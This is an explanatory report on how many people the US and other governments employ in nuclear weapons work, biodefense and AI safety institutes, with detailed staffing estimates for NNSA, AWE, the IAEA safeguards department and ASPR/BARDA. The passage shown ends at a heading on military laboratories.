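# How many people governments employ on nuclear weapons, biodefense and AI safety

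## Who counts as a government worker in each field

Governments employ specialist staff to work on nuclear weapons, biological threats and, since 2023, the risks of advanced artificial intelligence. The US nuclear weapons laboratories and plants employ tens of thousands of people, while the early AI safety institutes had one or two hundred technical staff at most. The biodefense agencies fall somewhere in between.

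Those orders of magnitude are about right, but the figures cover different kinds of workers. The nuclear figure includes everyone employed at sites that private companies run for the government, including physicists, machinists and guards. The AI figure covers only researchers and engineers who work directly for a government department. The biodefense figure usually includes the officials who sign the contracts but not the staff of the firms that do the laboratory work. These differences in counting explain part, but not all, of the gap between the fields.

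### The institutions

Congress set up the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) in 2000 as a semi-autonomous part of the US Department of Energy. *The U.S. Nuclear Security Enterprise* (Congressional Research Service, 2025) lists its four missions: maintaining the warhead stockpile, stopping the spread of nuclear weapons and materials, countering nuclear terrorism, and supplying reactors for Navy ships. Most of the warhead work happens at eight government-owned sites (three laboratories, four production plants and a test site in Nevada). The Defense Department owns the missiles, bombers and submarines and employs their crews, so NNSA staff figures don't include those crews.

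The Administration for Strategic Preparedness and Response (ASPR) is the emergency preparedness agency of the US health department. It describes itself as the country's lead health security agency, and its goals for fiscal years 2026 to 2029 include helping state and local governments prepare and securing the medical supply chain. It handles disasters of every kind, so a count of ASPR staff includes people who spend their time on hurricanes.

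The Biomedical Advanced Research and Development Authority (BARDA), which is part of ASPR, pays firms to develop vaccines, drugs, tests and devices for use against biological, chemical, radiological or nuclear threats. These products are called medical countermeasures. BARDA's own staff choose the projects and manage the contracts.

An AI safety institute is a government body that tests advanced AI systems and studies their risks. Britain's is now called the AI Security Institute, and the American one is now the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Private companies build the systems that these institutes test.

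### People, hours and posts

Headcount is the number of people employed, whatever hours they work. US budget documents instead use full-time equivalents (FTEs), each equal to one person's full-time work for a year. The White House budget office (OMB) explains the calculation in *Section 85—Estimating Employment Levels and the Employment Summary (Schedule Q)* (2025). An agency divides the regular hours its employees worked in the fiscal year (October to September) by the number of paid hours for one full-time employee that year (2,088 in fiscal 2026). Regular hours include paid leave but not overtime, so an engineer who works sixty hours a week is still one FTE.

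Headcount and FTEs are nearly equal for an agency of full-time staff with little turnover. They differ when people work part-time. The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Workforce Statistics Sources* (2021) gives the example of 17 people working twenty hours a week, who count as 8.5 FTEs, and notes that an agency with 10 FTEs could have 20 employees. They also differ when an agency is growing or shrinking fast, which matters more here, because the year's FTEs understate a growing agency's final headcount and overstate a shrinking one's. For example, a new institute that grows steadily from 50 full-time people to 150 over one fiscal year will report about 100 FTEs, though it employs 150 people on the last day. An old agency that shrinks from 150 to 50 over the same year will also report about 100.

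The official data can also mislead in smaller ways. Under the OMB rules, an agency counts the staff it employs even if another agency pays for them, so the money and the people can appear in different agencies' figures. Some national security bodies do not have to report. Uniformed personnel are listed separately, as "average strength" rather than FTEs. When the Congressional Research Service described the government's main database of civilian headcounts in 2021, it omitted both the armed forces and the health department's uniformed officers. A count of biodefense workers based only on the civilian tables will therefore miss some doctors and scientists in uniform.

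The number of government posts can differ from the number of people employed. Budget documents give actual FTEs for the past year but only estimates for the current and next years. OMB tells agencies to include only funded posts, and an agency may think it needs more. GAO, Congress's audit office, reported in *National Nuclear Security Administration* (2024) that NNSA's planned budget requests through fiscal 2026 stayed about 200 federal positions below the need identified in the agency's own 2020 study.

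The Energy Department office that cleans up old nuclear sites had 856 full-time employees at the end of fiscal 2025, down from 1,272 two years earlier. GAO put its need at 1,515. Reporting the staffing need as the current headcount would overstate the office's size by about three-quarters, and using the older headcount would overstate it by about half. New institutions can be overcounted too, because a government can announce a hiring target long before it fills the jobs.

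### Which staff, and in which countries

Technical staff are scientists, engineers and researchers. Counting only them is right for estimating how many people in a government can analyze an AI model or judge a warhead design. An estimate of what the government has committed to the problem should also include policy, operations, security and administrative staff, since a laboratory needs guards and a payroll office to keep running. A comparison should count the same kinds of staff on both sides, but the familiar one sets technical staff against all staff. The Congressional Research Service's site figures for the nuclear complex are totals of permanent employees. They include some people who do no weapons work, because the three laboratories also do research for other national purposes.

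The usual comparison also mixes countries. Its nuclear figure is American, while its AI figure is often British or a total for several countries' institutes. Other nuclear-armed states also have weapons workforces, some of them secret, so a world total for nuclear weapons would be partly guesswork. A world total for AI safety institutes only requires adding up a short list. Comparing fields within one country avoids the problem but leaves out countries where the balance may be different.

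People comparing these fields most often forget to separate staff by purpose. Risk-reduction staff work mainly to make a catastrophe less likely or less harmful, while other staff build or maintain the dangerous technology. NNSA employs both. Its nonproliferation account made up $2.3 billion of a $30 billion budget request for fiscal 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service, and most of the rest was for warheads. An AI safety institute employs almost nobody to build AI. The AI counterparts of warhead designers work for private companies, so they are not counted as government workers. A fair comparison therefore either excludes weapons builders from the nuclear count or includes AI companies' engineers in the AI count.

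Sorting people by their main task lets a reader see which kind of work a number contains. Defenders of nuclear deterrence would object to this split because they believe the arsenal itself prevents war, so a machinist who makes uranium parts reduces risk as much as an inspector who tracks stolen material. They may be right about deterrence, but their argument would make every weapons builder in every nuclear state a risk-reduction worker. By the same reasoning, an AI company that says it must build powerful systems first, to keep them out of worse hands, could count its whole staff. Some workers are hard to classify under any rule. For example, engineers who make sure that a warhead cannot go off by accident are both maintaining a weapon and preventing a disaster.

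### Contractors and grantees

US law defines a federal employee narrowly, as someone who holds an appointment, performs a federal function and works under the supervision of a federal official. Contractor employees work for companies that the government pays, and grantees are researchers, or their universities, that the government funds to do a project. Neither group appears in the official full-time-equivalent (FTE) tables.

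For nuclear weapons this leaves out nearly everybody. NNSA's sites run under management and operating contracts, in which a company or consortium operates a government-owned site and employs its staff. GAO reported in May 2024 that about 1,800 federal staff oversaw more than 55,000 employees of these contractors. A count of federal employees alone would miss some 97 percent of the workforce. The clean-up office has much the same shape: as of August 2026 it was spending about 95 percent of its budget on contracting, with a contractor workforce that GAO (2026) put at over 25,000. (Whether those 25,000 belong in a count of nuclear weapons workers is another judgement call. They deal with contamination left over from decades of weapons production and nuclear energy research, and make no weapons.)

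The size of the US government workforce depends on who is counted. The official count for 1996 was 1.9 million full-time civil servants. In *The True Size of Government*, Paul Light (1999), a scholar of public administration, added contractors, grantees and the state and local employees who carry out federal mandates, and arrived at about 17 million people who provided the government with goods and services. His later estimates leave out the mandates and are smaller, but still several times the official count. He estimated that in 2017 there were 2.6 full-time-equivalent contract and grant workers for every federal employee.

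In Brookings' *The true size of government is nearing a record high*, Light traced the gap to a cap of 2 million permanent federal employees that Representative Jamie Whitten wrote in 1950, during the Korean War. Congress repealed the cap in the 1960s, but presidents and legislators went on imposing ceilings and freezes, and none of them found a way to count contractors. The work grew anyway, and it went to people who weren't counted. NNSA fits this pattern. Congress limits its federal staff to around 2,000, so that number would stay roughly the same even if the weapons programme doubled.

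Light's totals are good enough to show that the official count misleads, but much too rough to use as headcounts for a single agency. Light's analysts took the government's records of contract and grant spending, sorted each purchase by industry, and used a model of the US economy to estimate, rather than count, the jobs it supported at the firm that won the contract and at that firm's suppliers. This gives the whole Energy Department a blended workforce of 367,000 in 2020, which is several times the payroll of the nuclear weapons sites and covers everything else the department does. Because these estimates are derived from spending, anyone who used them to compare two fields would be comparing the fields' spending rather than their numbers of workers.

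The estimates also rely on old data. Pitts (2025), in *The Impact on the Labor Market of Potential Reductions in Federal Employment*, put the total at about 8.3 million FTEs for February 2025, but had to assume that the 2017 ratio still held because no newer one was usable for the whole series. Under that assumption, an agency that replaces a hundred officials with a hundred contractors appears to have shrunk by several hundred people.

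Each nuclear site reports its own employees, so no model is needed to estimate their number. Biodefense workers are harder to identify at BARDA's contractors, because a vaccine firm's staff may divide their week between a government project and several commercial ones. Brookings' *Is government too big*, from early 2025, distinguishes contracts for products from contracts for services. The largest single federal contract of fiscal 2022 was for ten million doses of Pfizer's Covid-19 treatment, and few people would count Pfizer's production workers as government employees. Some service contractors, however, sit in government offices, use government email addresses and do much the same job as the officials beside them. The staff of a weapons laboratory are closer to this second group, because they work at a government site on the government's programme, and the work would stop without them.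 There is therefore a good case for counting them and leaving out the supplier of their computers.

A hypothetical agency has 100 officials, pays for 900 contractor employees who run its laboratories, and funds 300 researchers at universities. Its headcount is 100 if only government employees count, 1,000 with the contractors, and 1,300 with the grantees as well, and all three figures are defensible. Compared with an institute that has 100 officials and does everything in-house, the agency is the same size, ten times as large, or thirteen times as large, depending on who is counted. The unit can also change the total. If the university researchers each give a third of their time to the agency's project, they are 300 people but only 100 FTEs, and the widest total falls from 1,300 people to 1,100 FTEs.

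NNSA has about 1,800 staff by one count and 62,465 by another, and both are correct. The first is GAO's May 2024 figure for federal staff alone. The second, which the Congressional Research Service takes from NNSA's stockpile plan, is for fiscal 2023 and includes employees at the contractor-run sites. Without those details, the figures seem to contradict each other, and a writer could pick whichever suits the argument. This report therefore gives the date, the unit and who is included for every figure that follows.

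## The nuclear weapons workforce and the part that reduces risk

GAO reported in July 2026 that the contractors at NNSA's eight sites employed about 59,000 people, compared with more than 55,000 in its May 2024 figure. These figures suggest growth of about 7 percent in two years, but other official totals make it hard to be sure that the workforce grew at all.

NNSA's total of 62,465 for fiscal 2023 includes federal staff. Excluding them leaves about 60,600 contractor employees, already more than GAO's figure for 2026. The site figures that NNSA gave the Congressional Research Service for October 2024 add up to 63,590. The Department of Energy's *Weapons Activities FY 2026 Congressional Justification* (2025) gives about 65,500. A year later, the department's *National Nuclear Security Administration Overview FY 2027 Congressional Justification* put the total back at about 60,000.

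Some of this movement probably comes from Savannah River in South Carolina, where NNSA took over the main contract from the department's clean-up office. The Department of Energy reported that the transfer added 13,000 people to the nuclear complex, but the October 2024 figure for the site was 6,400. Some of those workers treat old radioactive waste, so a total that includes all of them will be several thousand higher than one that doesn't. GAO's 59,000 is the best figure to use because it is the most recent and comes from an auditor, but it could be off by several thousand.

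The site totals also leave people out, because NNSA asks the sites to report only regular employees for its annual stockpile plan. Los Alamos had 9,677 regular employees in fiscal 2021, out of a total workforce of 13,494, according to LANL (2022). The rest were students, postdoctoral researchers, limited-term staff, building-trades workers, visitors and outside contractors. If the same proportion held at every site, the 63,590 permanent employees in October 2024 would imply a total workforce of nearly 89,000. That is probably too high, since factories take on fewer students than research laboratories do.

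By any of these counts, the complex is much smaller than it was in the Cold War. The Congressional Research Service cites a US government estimate that more than 115,000 people developed and produced nuclear weapons at 14 facilities at the end of the 1980s.

A small federal staff oversees the contractors. The Department of Energy's *Federal Salaries and Expenses FY 2027 Congressional Justification* lists 1,967 full-time-equivalent posts for fiscal 2025 and 1,846 for 2026, and requests 1,992 for 2027. About 70 percent of the 2026 posts are at headquarters. The Los Alamos field office has 73, for a laboratory with 12,800 permanent employees.

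This federal figure omits the Office of Secure Transportation and the federal staff of the Naval Reactors office, whose salaries come from other accounts. The Office of Secure Transportation moves warheads and nuclear material by road and air with about 300 federal agents and 250 support staff. The contractor figure of 59,000 omits the Naval Nuclear Laboratory, which has 8,000 contractor employees but is not one of the eight sites. Adding the laboratory, the transport office and the 1,846 federal FTEs to the contractor figure brings NNSA's workforce to roughly 69,000, not counting the federal Naval Reactors staff.

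### What the workers do

The table gives the October 2024 figures that NNSA supplied to the Congressional Research Service. They count permanent employees and are rounded.

| Site | Main weapons work | Permanent employees |
|---|---|---|
| Sandia (New Mexico and California) | Designs the non-nuclear parts of warheads and fits the whole weapon together on paper | 14,200 |
| Los Alamos (New Mexico) | Designs warheads; makes plutonium cores and detonators | 12,800 |
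| Livermore (California) | Designs warheads; studies explosives and fusion | 8,600 |
| Kansas City (Missouri) | Makes and buys non-nuclear parts | 6,950 |
| Y-12 (Tennessee) | Makes uranium and lithium parts | 6,800 |
| Savannah River (South Carolina) | Processes tritium gas; will make plutonium cores | 6,400 |
| Pantex (Texas) | Assembles, repairs and takes apart warheads | 4,600 |
| Nevada | Runs underground experiments on plutonium | 3,240 |
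| Total | | 63,590 |

The three laboratories employ 56 percent of these people, the four production sites 39 percent and Nevada 5 percent. Los Alamos and Livermore design the nuclear part of a warhead. Sandia designs the non-nuclear parts, such as the power sources, the electronics and the mechanism that arms and fires the weapon. The production sites make the parts and send them to Pantex for assembly. Some of the work is continual because tritium (a radioactive form of hydrogen used in modern warheads) decays and workers have to keep refilling its reservoirs.

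The United States exploded nuclear weapons in tests in Nevada until a moratorium began in 1992. Scientists there now compress plutonium with high explosives, without starting a self-sustaining chain reaction, and use the results to check the computer models the laboratories rely on.

The site totals don't show how many people do each kind of work, but the budget gives a rough idea. Of the $20,378 million that Congress provided for Weapons Activities in fiscal 2026, 29 percent went to maintaining and modernizing warheads, and 26 percent to rebuilding the capacity to make their parts. Research, design and certification took 16 percent, as did running and repairing the sites. Security and secure transport together took 8 percent, and most of the rest went to computing. These shares are calculated from the amounts in the Department of Energy's fiscal 2027 overview.

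Budget shares are a poor substitute for a count of staff by occupation, particularly where a program pays for construction. The new uranium plant at Y-12 alone will cost an estimated $10.35 billion. The shares still show that most of the workforce designs, builds or maintains weapons, or keeps the sites running for people who do. If the 59,000 staff were divided in the same proportions as the budget, about 3,000 would work on site security.

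Guards are hard to classify. A guard at Pantex protects warheads and plutonium from theft, which could be catastrophic. But the plutonium is there because the government keeps an arsenal, so the guard is reducing a danger that the rest of the site creates. The same is true of the agents who drive the trucks. Including both groups would raise the estimate of risk-reduction staff considerably.

### An estimate of the nonproliferation staff

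NNSA's clearest risk-reduction work is in its Defense Nuclear Nonproliferation account. In the absence of a headcount for that work, the account's share of the budget can serve as a proxy. For fiscal 2026 the base funding was $2,367 million for nonproliferation and $20,378 million for weapons. The calculation is:

- $2,367 million + $20,378 million = $22,745 million
- $2,367 million ÷ $22,745 million = 10.4 percent
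- 10.4 percent of 59,000 people = about 6,100 people

So the answer is roughly 6,000, on the assumption that a dollar supports the same number of workers in both accounts. Other reasonable choices give different answers:

| Method | Nonproliferation share | People, out of 59,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Fiscal 2026 base funding | 10.4% | 6,100 |
| Adding the one-off $3,885 million for weapons from the 2025 tax and spending law | 8.9% | 5,200 |
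| Leaving out the program that rebuilds production capacity | 13.6% | 8,000 |
| Leaving counterterrorism and emergency response out of the nonproliferation side | 8.3% | 4,900 |
| Fiscal 2027 request | 8.0% | 4,700 |
| Adding site security and secure transport to the nonproliferation side | 17.9% | 10,500 |

The first five rows range from about 5,000 to 8,000 people. The last row includes guards and couriers, for readers who would count them with the inspectors.

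The proxy has errors in both directions. Construction inflates the weapons account without adding a matching number of permanent staff, so the simple share probably understates the nonproliferation workforce. But some nonproliferation money is spent outside the eight sites, on work abroad and on staff at other Energy Department laboratories, such as Oak Ridge and Pacific Northwest, who are not among the 59,000. Some of the 59,000 also work for other agencies, such as the Defense Department, and belong to neither account. A reasonable single estimate is 6,000, give or take a couple of thousand. A count of staff by program would be much better, though it would need a rule for scientists who divide their time between warheads and detecting other countries' bombs.

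The Congressional Research Service's *National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) FY2027 Budget and Policy Issues* (2026) describes several kinds of work that the account covers. The largest part, with $809 million in fiscal 2026, is research on detecting foreign weapons production, diverted material and nuclear explosions. By the same proxy, it would support about 2,000 people. Global Material Security ($525 million) helps other countries protect nuclear and radioactive material and catch smugglers. Its work includes replacing hospital blood irradiators that use cesium chloride, a powder that could be used in a dirty bomb. Another program ($328 million) removes highly enriched uranium and plutonium from civilian use. A smaller one ($212 million) reviews export applications and develops tools for checking treaties and monitoring Iran's nuclear program. Counterterrorism and incident response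 ($531 million) includes the emergency teams that provided security at the 2026 World Cup.

Nonproliferation is becoming a smaller part of NNSA's budget. For fiscal 2027 NNSA asked for 35 percent more for weapons and 1 percent more for nonproliferation. Within the nonproliferation request, money for emergency response would rise by 29 percent, while the other programs would together lose 10 percent. The bill that the House Appropriations Committee reported in May 2026 would cut the nonproliferation account to $2.08 billion. The committee's reason was that foreign countries should depend less on the United States in the long run. At a hearing in April, some senators had asked NNSA about cuts to both the nonproliferation budget and its staff.

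Growth in the federal workforce follows the same pattern. The fiscal 2027 request would add 136 full-time-equivalent posts paid from the main salaries account, and the Department of Energy attributes all of them to nuclear modernization. Ten more posts, paid from a shared departmental fund, would mostly support attachés at diplomatic missions overseas.

### Whether looking after warheads reduces risk

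The estimate of 6,000 leaves out the people who look after warheads. NNSA and other defenders of deterrence would object to that. In NNSA's *Fiscal Year 2025 Stockpile Stewardship and Management Plan* (2024), Jill Hruby, then the agency's administrator, called the arsenal an essential contributor to more than 75 years of global stability. On this view, an enemy that doubts whether American warheads work may be more willing to attack.

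The case rests on safety as well as deterrence. Warheads contain high explosives and radioactive metal, and they age. Workers have to take samples apart, look for faults and replace worn parts, and doing this badly makes the arsenal more likely to go wrong. NNSA also has a program to prevent sabotage of weapons and the equipment used to design and make them, which matters more as the parts become digital. A government that planned to keep nuclear weapons for only ten more years would still need people to do this work until then.

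There is an argument from testing too. The United States has not exploded a nuclear weapon since 1992, on the basis of a continuing judgement that it can keep its stockpile safe and effective without doing so. The laboratories' experiments and computer models support that judgement. If they stopped producing confidence, a president might order a test, and other countries might follow. A physicist who works on plutonium aging could therefore be helping to keep the moratorium in place, even though the same physicist is helping to keep the bombs working. (Nevada also maintains the ability to resume explosive testing within 36 months of a presidential order, which complicates the argument somewhat.)

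Critics of the arsenal can accept much of this and still reject the conclusion. Preventing an accident with a warhead is valuable only while the warhead exists, and dismantling it would remove the danger permanently. A reliable weapon will also kill as many people as its designers intended if deterrence fails. And if American deterrence depends on convincing rivals that the arsenal is improving, those rivals have a reason to improve their own.

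The share of the work that is still maintenance also matters. After the Cold War, stewardship mostly meant inspecting old warheads and extending their lives. According to GAO, the work has since shifted to modernizing the weapons and rebuilding the factories while sustaining the existing stockpile. Going by the Congressional Research Service's list, seven warhead modernization programs received about $2.9 billion of the $5.2 billion for stockpile management in fiscal 2025. Those programs and the one that rebuilds production capacity together received 43 percent of all Weapons Activities funding. Congress requires NNSA to develop the capacity to make 80 plutonium cores a year, and a House defense bill would raise the goal to at least 180 a year by 2050.

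Some modernization improves safety, since a rebuilt warhead can have better locks and less sensitive parts. But the safety argument is weaker for a worker who helps produce a new type of weapon than for one who inspects an old type. Counting the first worker as risk-reduction staff requires believing both that deterrence works and that the new weapon deters more than it provokes. A headcount can separate the groups, but it can't settle that question. About 6,000 people work in nonproliferation, perhaps 4,000 or 5,000 more work in security and transport, and a much larger group does work whose effect on risk depends on one's view of nuclear weapons.

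### The cuts of 2025 and the attempt to rehire

In February 2025, the Energy Department dismissed some of NNSA's newer federal employees as part of the Trump administration's cuts to the civil service. News reports put the number at more than 300, while the department said it was fewer than 50. Within days NNSA reversed all but 28 of the dismissals, but it had trouble reaching some of the people it wanted back because it had already shut off their work email.

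The second shock came in October, during a government shutdown, when NNSA sent about 1,400 federal employees home without pay and kept fewer than 400 at work. Most of the officials who supervise the nuclear complex were absent for about three weeks. The contractors' employees, who design and build the weapons, mostly kept working and were still paid because the sites had money left from earlier funding. The furloughed employees made up about 2 percent of the workforce.

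The annual FTE figures don't clearly show either event, but they do show a longer decline. In June 2025 the Department of Energy (2025) requested money to pay 2,003 federal FTEs in fiscal 2026. Its later budget shows 1,846 for that year, 157 fewer. Brandon Williams, the NNSA administrator, told lawmakers in April 2026 that the agency planned to hire about 100 federal employees to rebuild after its losses (Salem, 2026, *NNSA Williams*). The fiscal 2027 budget request is for a larger increase, of 146 FTEs. Even if NNSA fills all those posts, it will have only 25 more FTEs than in fiscal 2025.

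NNSA already had trouble keeping staff. About 19 percent of its federal employees were eligible to retire in fiscal 2023, and it expected that share to reach about 34 percent by 2028. It competes for engineers with private industry, the Defense Department and its own contractors. GAO found in 2024 that NNSA had offered more incentive payments and gone to more recruiting events, but had no regular process for studying why people left and had not checked which events produced the most candidates. In an example GAO gave of weak oversight, federal staff on one major project did not notice cost and schedule problems early enough, which was partly why NNSA eventually cancelled it.

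The contractors are also short of experienced staff. An NNSA review completed in 2022 found that at least 40 percent of their staff had spent less than five years in the nuclear complex. New employees need security clearances and long training before they can do some of the work, and they learn much of it from older colleagues. The laboratories' directors also blamed a shortage of housing and office space, according to the Congressional Research Service. If the complex replaces 1,000 retiring specialists with 1,000 recruits, its headcount stays the same, but it can do less work for several years.

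NNSA doesn't have a settled estimate of how many scientists and engineers it will need. In 2023 it began a 20-year plan for its research facilities and staff, and asked the sites what extra workforce they would need. Their answers came to $1.2 billion a year. GAO reported in July 2026 that this alone exceeded what NNSA had expected to spend on additional staff, equipment and facilities combined. The laboratories had also interpreted the question differently, and two of them had counted some staff under equipment and program costs. NNSA judged the data unreliable, published its plans for buildings, and postponed the workforce analysis without setting a date. GAO recommended that NNSA complete the analysis, and NNSA has since outlined steps to do so.

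This makes it hard to say whether 59,000 people is too many or too few. The contractors at the sites have an interest in asking for more, so their estimates deserve some suspicion. But NNSA has not produced better ones, and its workload has grown.

### Britain's weapons establishment and the international inspectors

Britain's equivalent of the American laboratories and plants is the Atomic Weapons Establishment (AWE), which designs, makes and maintains the country's warheads, mainly at Aldermaston and Burghfield in Berkshire. It had roughly 9,000 employees in 2025. Private companies used to run it under contract, much as they run the American sites. In 2021 it became a company wholly owned by the Ministry of Defence, which moved thousands of people into the public sector without changing their jobs.

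AWE's total, like the American one, combines weapons work with risk reduction. Most of its staff work on the warhead program, which includes a replacement for the current design. A small number work on risk reduction in the narrower sense, such as monitoring seismic signals for foreign nuclear tests and developing ways to verify disarmament. Applying the American 10 percent to AWE would give about 900 people, but there is little reason to think the British share is the same, because the American figure comes from a separate nonproliferation budget that funds programs worldwide.

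The safeguards department of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) in Vienna checks that countries are not secretly diverting material from civilian nuclear programs to make bombs. Inspectors visit plants, count and measure the material, collect samples and maintain cameras and seals, while analysts at headquarters compare the results with what governments have declared. In the mid-2020s the department had between 800 and 900 staff and contractors, of whom fewer than 300 were inspectors.

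Almost all of those people are risk-reduction staff under the strict definition, so the department is one of the few nuclear bodies whose total can be used without separating out other staff. It covers civilian nuclear programs in most of the world with fewer people than Nevada, the smallest of the eight American sites, employs to support one country's arsenal. The department also gets help that is not counted in its headcount. Member governments lend it experts and laboratories, and NNSA's nonproliferation program develops some of the technology its inspectors use.

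## Staff of biodefense agencies and military biological programmes

The United States gave up its biological weapons in 1969 and signed a treaty banning them in 1972. American biodefense agencies therefore employ nobody like a warhead designer, and almost all of their people are risk-reduction staff, as the nuclear inspectors in Vienna are. (This doesn't hold everywhere. The Soviet Union signed the same treaty and went on employing tens of thousands of people in a secret weapons program.)

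Biodefense staff are hard to count because the field has no clear boundary. Preparing for an anthrax attack overlaps with preparing for an influenza pandemic, which overlaps with ordinary public health. Depending on the definition, the American total ranges from a few hundred people to nearly 50,000.

### ASPR's 950 posts

ASPR's *Justification of Estimates for Appropriations Committee* for fiscal 2027 lists 950 full-time-equivalent posts, 838 for civilians and 112 for uniformed health officers.

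| Program | Fiscal 2025 | Fiscal 2026 | Fiscal 2027 request |
|---|---|---|---|
| BARDA | 268 | 268 | in central account |
| Strategic National Stockpile | 181 | 181 | in central account |
| National Disaster Medical System | 179 | 179 | 179 |
| Operations | 124 | 124 | in central account |
| Preparedness and Emergency Operations | 54 | 88 | in central account |
| Policy and Planning | 37 | 37 | in central account |
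| Health Care Readiness and Recovery | 37 | 37 | 37 |
| Coordination Operations and Response Element | 34 | 0 | 0 |
| Pandemic Preparedness and Biodefense | 25 | 25 | in central account |
| Medical Reserve Corps | 11 | 11 | program abolished |
| New central account for salaries | 0 | 0 | 734 |
| Total | 950 | 950 | 950 |

The total of 950 seems to be a planning figure that ASPR carries forward from year to year. It is the same in all three years, even though the agency went through layoffs in the first. In fiscal 2026, the coordination office loses its 34 posts and the emergency operations program gains 34. The 2027 request would abolish the Medical Reserve Corps, a network of local volunteers, but the posts in the new central account add up to 734 only if the Corps's 11 staff are still included. The request would also cut hospital readiness funding from $307 million to $30 million while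 keeping all 37 people who manage it.

About half of the posts have a clear connection to biodefense. BARDA and the Strategic National Stockpile, which stores drugs and vaccines for emergencies, together have 449 posts. The National Disaster Medical System sends medical teams to disasters of every kind, which in 2025 included the Los Angeles wildfires and a plane crash in Washington. Even the program called Pandemic Preparedness and Biodefense mostly works to bring the manufacture of ordinary medicines back to the United States.

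The 449 staff don't work only on biological threats either. BARDA also pays for treatments for nerve agents, radiation sickness and burns from a nuclear explosion, and the budget doesn't divide its staff by threat. Some staff couldn't be assigned to a single threat, such as a contracting officer who handles both an Ebola vaccine and a burn dressing.

### People in post after the 2025 cuts

The US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) publishes plans for government shutdowns, and these are a better guide to how many people ASPR actually employs. Each plan gives the number of ASPR staff who would keep working and the percentage of the agency they make up, so a reader can work out the total:

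- December 2024: 784 people were 72 percent of staff, which implies about 1,090.
- January 2026: 663 people were 72 percent of staff, which implies about 920.

The second plan also gives percentages for two subgroups, and only a total of about 915 fits all three. ASPR therefore lost about 175 people, or 16 percent, in just over a year. The number of uniformed officers fell faster, from 113 in HHS's earlier plan to 75 in the later one. The budget table still lists 112 uniformed officers for fiscal 2026, so that part of the table appears to describe the agency before the cuts.

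These plans are rough. Axios' *HHS would furlough nearly 32,500 in shutdown* (2025) reported 79,717 employees for the whole department, based on the September 2025 plan. In January 2026, HHS put the total at 74,210, about 5,500 lower. A Healthcare Dive analysis found that almost 3,000 people left between the fall of 2025 and January. An error of that relative size would change the ASPR estimate by a few dozen people, so 900 is a safe round number.

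Some of the losses were in core biodefense work. According to Powers Health's *700 CDC layoffs reversed amid backlash over cuts to disease response teams* (2025), a former HHS official told the press that layoff notices had gone to ASPR staff with top-secret clearances who worked with intelligence agencies on pandemics and weaponized pathogens. Others who got notices had helped run biodefense drills or monitored outbreak data for the department's operations center. The department's spokesman said the divisions had designated everyone who received a notice as non-essential.

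A third official count is about five times as large. Becker's Hospital Review's *Ranked*, which uses data from the government's personnel office, gives ASPR 5,123 employees in fiscal 2024 and 4,679 in December 2025. The difference is probably due to the disaster medical system, whose responders, GAO reported in 2020, are doctors, nurses and others who usually work outside the federal government and become federal employees only intermittently. HHS had set a target of 6,290 responders in 2018. If ASPR has 915 regular staff, the other 3,760 or so are probably these responders. They would add little to a count based on hours worked. If each worked two forty-hour weeks a year, together they would come to 144 FTEs.

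ASPR has about 900 staff, or about 4,700 if the count includes people who work for it only part of the year. The smaller number is the right one for biodefense, because a nurse who spends two weeks at a hurricane shelter isn't a biodefense worker for the year, although that nurse would be very useful in an epidemic.

### How BARDA gets a vaccine made

The firms that BARDA pays would otherwise have little reason to develop these products, since nobody buys a smallpox drug in a normal year.

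The process starts with the Department of Homeland Security, which formally determines that an agent is a material threat, meaning that an attack with it could harm enough people to affect national security. The list has 17 threats, including chemical and radiological ones. The government needs this determination before it can buy countermeasures against the agent through Project BioShield, its fund for countermeasures with no commercial market.

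Next, an interagency group that ASPR leads decides what the country needs against each threat. It might require a vaccine that works in one dose, or a pill people can take at home after exposure. The group also has to state roughly how many people the product must cover, because that determines how much the government will buy.

The National Institutes of Health (NIH) pays for most of the basic research and early trials needed to develop a medical countermeasure. When a candidate looks promising, BARDA can take over and contract with the firm that owns it. BARDA typically pays for one stage of work at a time, with options on later stages, so it can stop if the product fails. Its staff choose between competing firms, negotiate terms, check the results and advise on manufacturing. They gave technical help to 80 manufacturers in fiscal 2025.

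The firm then applies to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) with BARDA's help. Researchers can't ethically infect volunteers with anthrax or Ebola to test a treatment, so for such products the FDA can accept evidence of effectiveness from animals, along with evidence of safety from people. ASPR's *Public Health Emergency Medical Countermeasures Enterprise Multiyear Budget* (2026) counts 110 approvals, licenses and clearances for BARDA-supported products by March 2026, up from 86 in January 2024.

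The last stage is buying the product and keeping it in stock. BioShield pays for the first purchases, sometimes before the firm has finished development, and this promise of a sale is a large part of what attracts firms. The Strategic National Stockpile later takes over and uses its own annual budget to replace doses as they expire. It has recently taken over two products from BioShield and expects up to eleven more by fiscal 2029. ASPR says the budget hasn't kept pace, and that products with no other buyer may be lost if the stockpile can't afford them.

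### Where the scientists work

In fiscal 2026 Congress gave BARDA $1,050 million for advanced development, $850 million for BioShield and $308 million for pandemic influenza. The budget lists no staff for BioShield or influenza because the same 268 people run all three programmes.

They can do this because companies do most of the work. BARDA's staff make a fairly small number of large decisions (BioShield has 17 active programs), and the companies employ the chemists, trial managers and production workers who carry them out. One of BioShield's recent successes is a freeze-dried version of the smallpox vaccine Jynneos, made by Bavarian Nordic, a Danish company that also sells travel vaccines, so some of the people working on American biodefense are in Denmark.

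The seniority of ASPR's staff fits this division of labor. Of its 818 employees on the main civil service scale, 720 are in the top three of the 15 grades, whereas a laboratory would need many more junior staff. The stockpile has 181 posts for an inventory worth $11.9 billion, and similarly pays commercial logistics companies to store much of it.

BARDA probably has more people working there than the 268 counted. Its budget for federal salaries and expenses is about $106 million, while pay and benefits for 268 people at ASPR's average cost would come to about $60 million. Rent, travel and computers account for some of the difference, and support contractors may account for some of the rest.

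Any count of the industry staff would be guesswork. BARDA has about $944 million for development, excluding salaries and expenses. If half of that paid for labor at $250,000 per person a year, it would support around 1,900 full-time workers. Changing either assumption could double or halve the answer, and BioShield purchases would add production workers who are even harder to assign. The calculation shows only that the firms BARDA funds probably employ several times as many people on its projects as BARDA does.

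Because the government relies on firms, it doesn't control this workforce. A weapons laboratory keeps its physicists between projects, but a vaccine firm whose contract ends will move its scientists to other products or let them go. HHS warned in its shutdown plan that a gap in funding for contract options could cause the loss of manufacturing capacity for entire product lines.

Funding can also change without a change in staff numbers. ASPR's *FY 2027 President’s Budget Request* proposes cutting BARDA's development money by 31 percent and BioShield's by 15 percent, on a like-for-like basis, while leaving the number of posts and BARDA's targets for new products unchanged. Most of the resulting job losses would be in companies, so federal employment tables would not show them.

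### The military and homeland security laboratories

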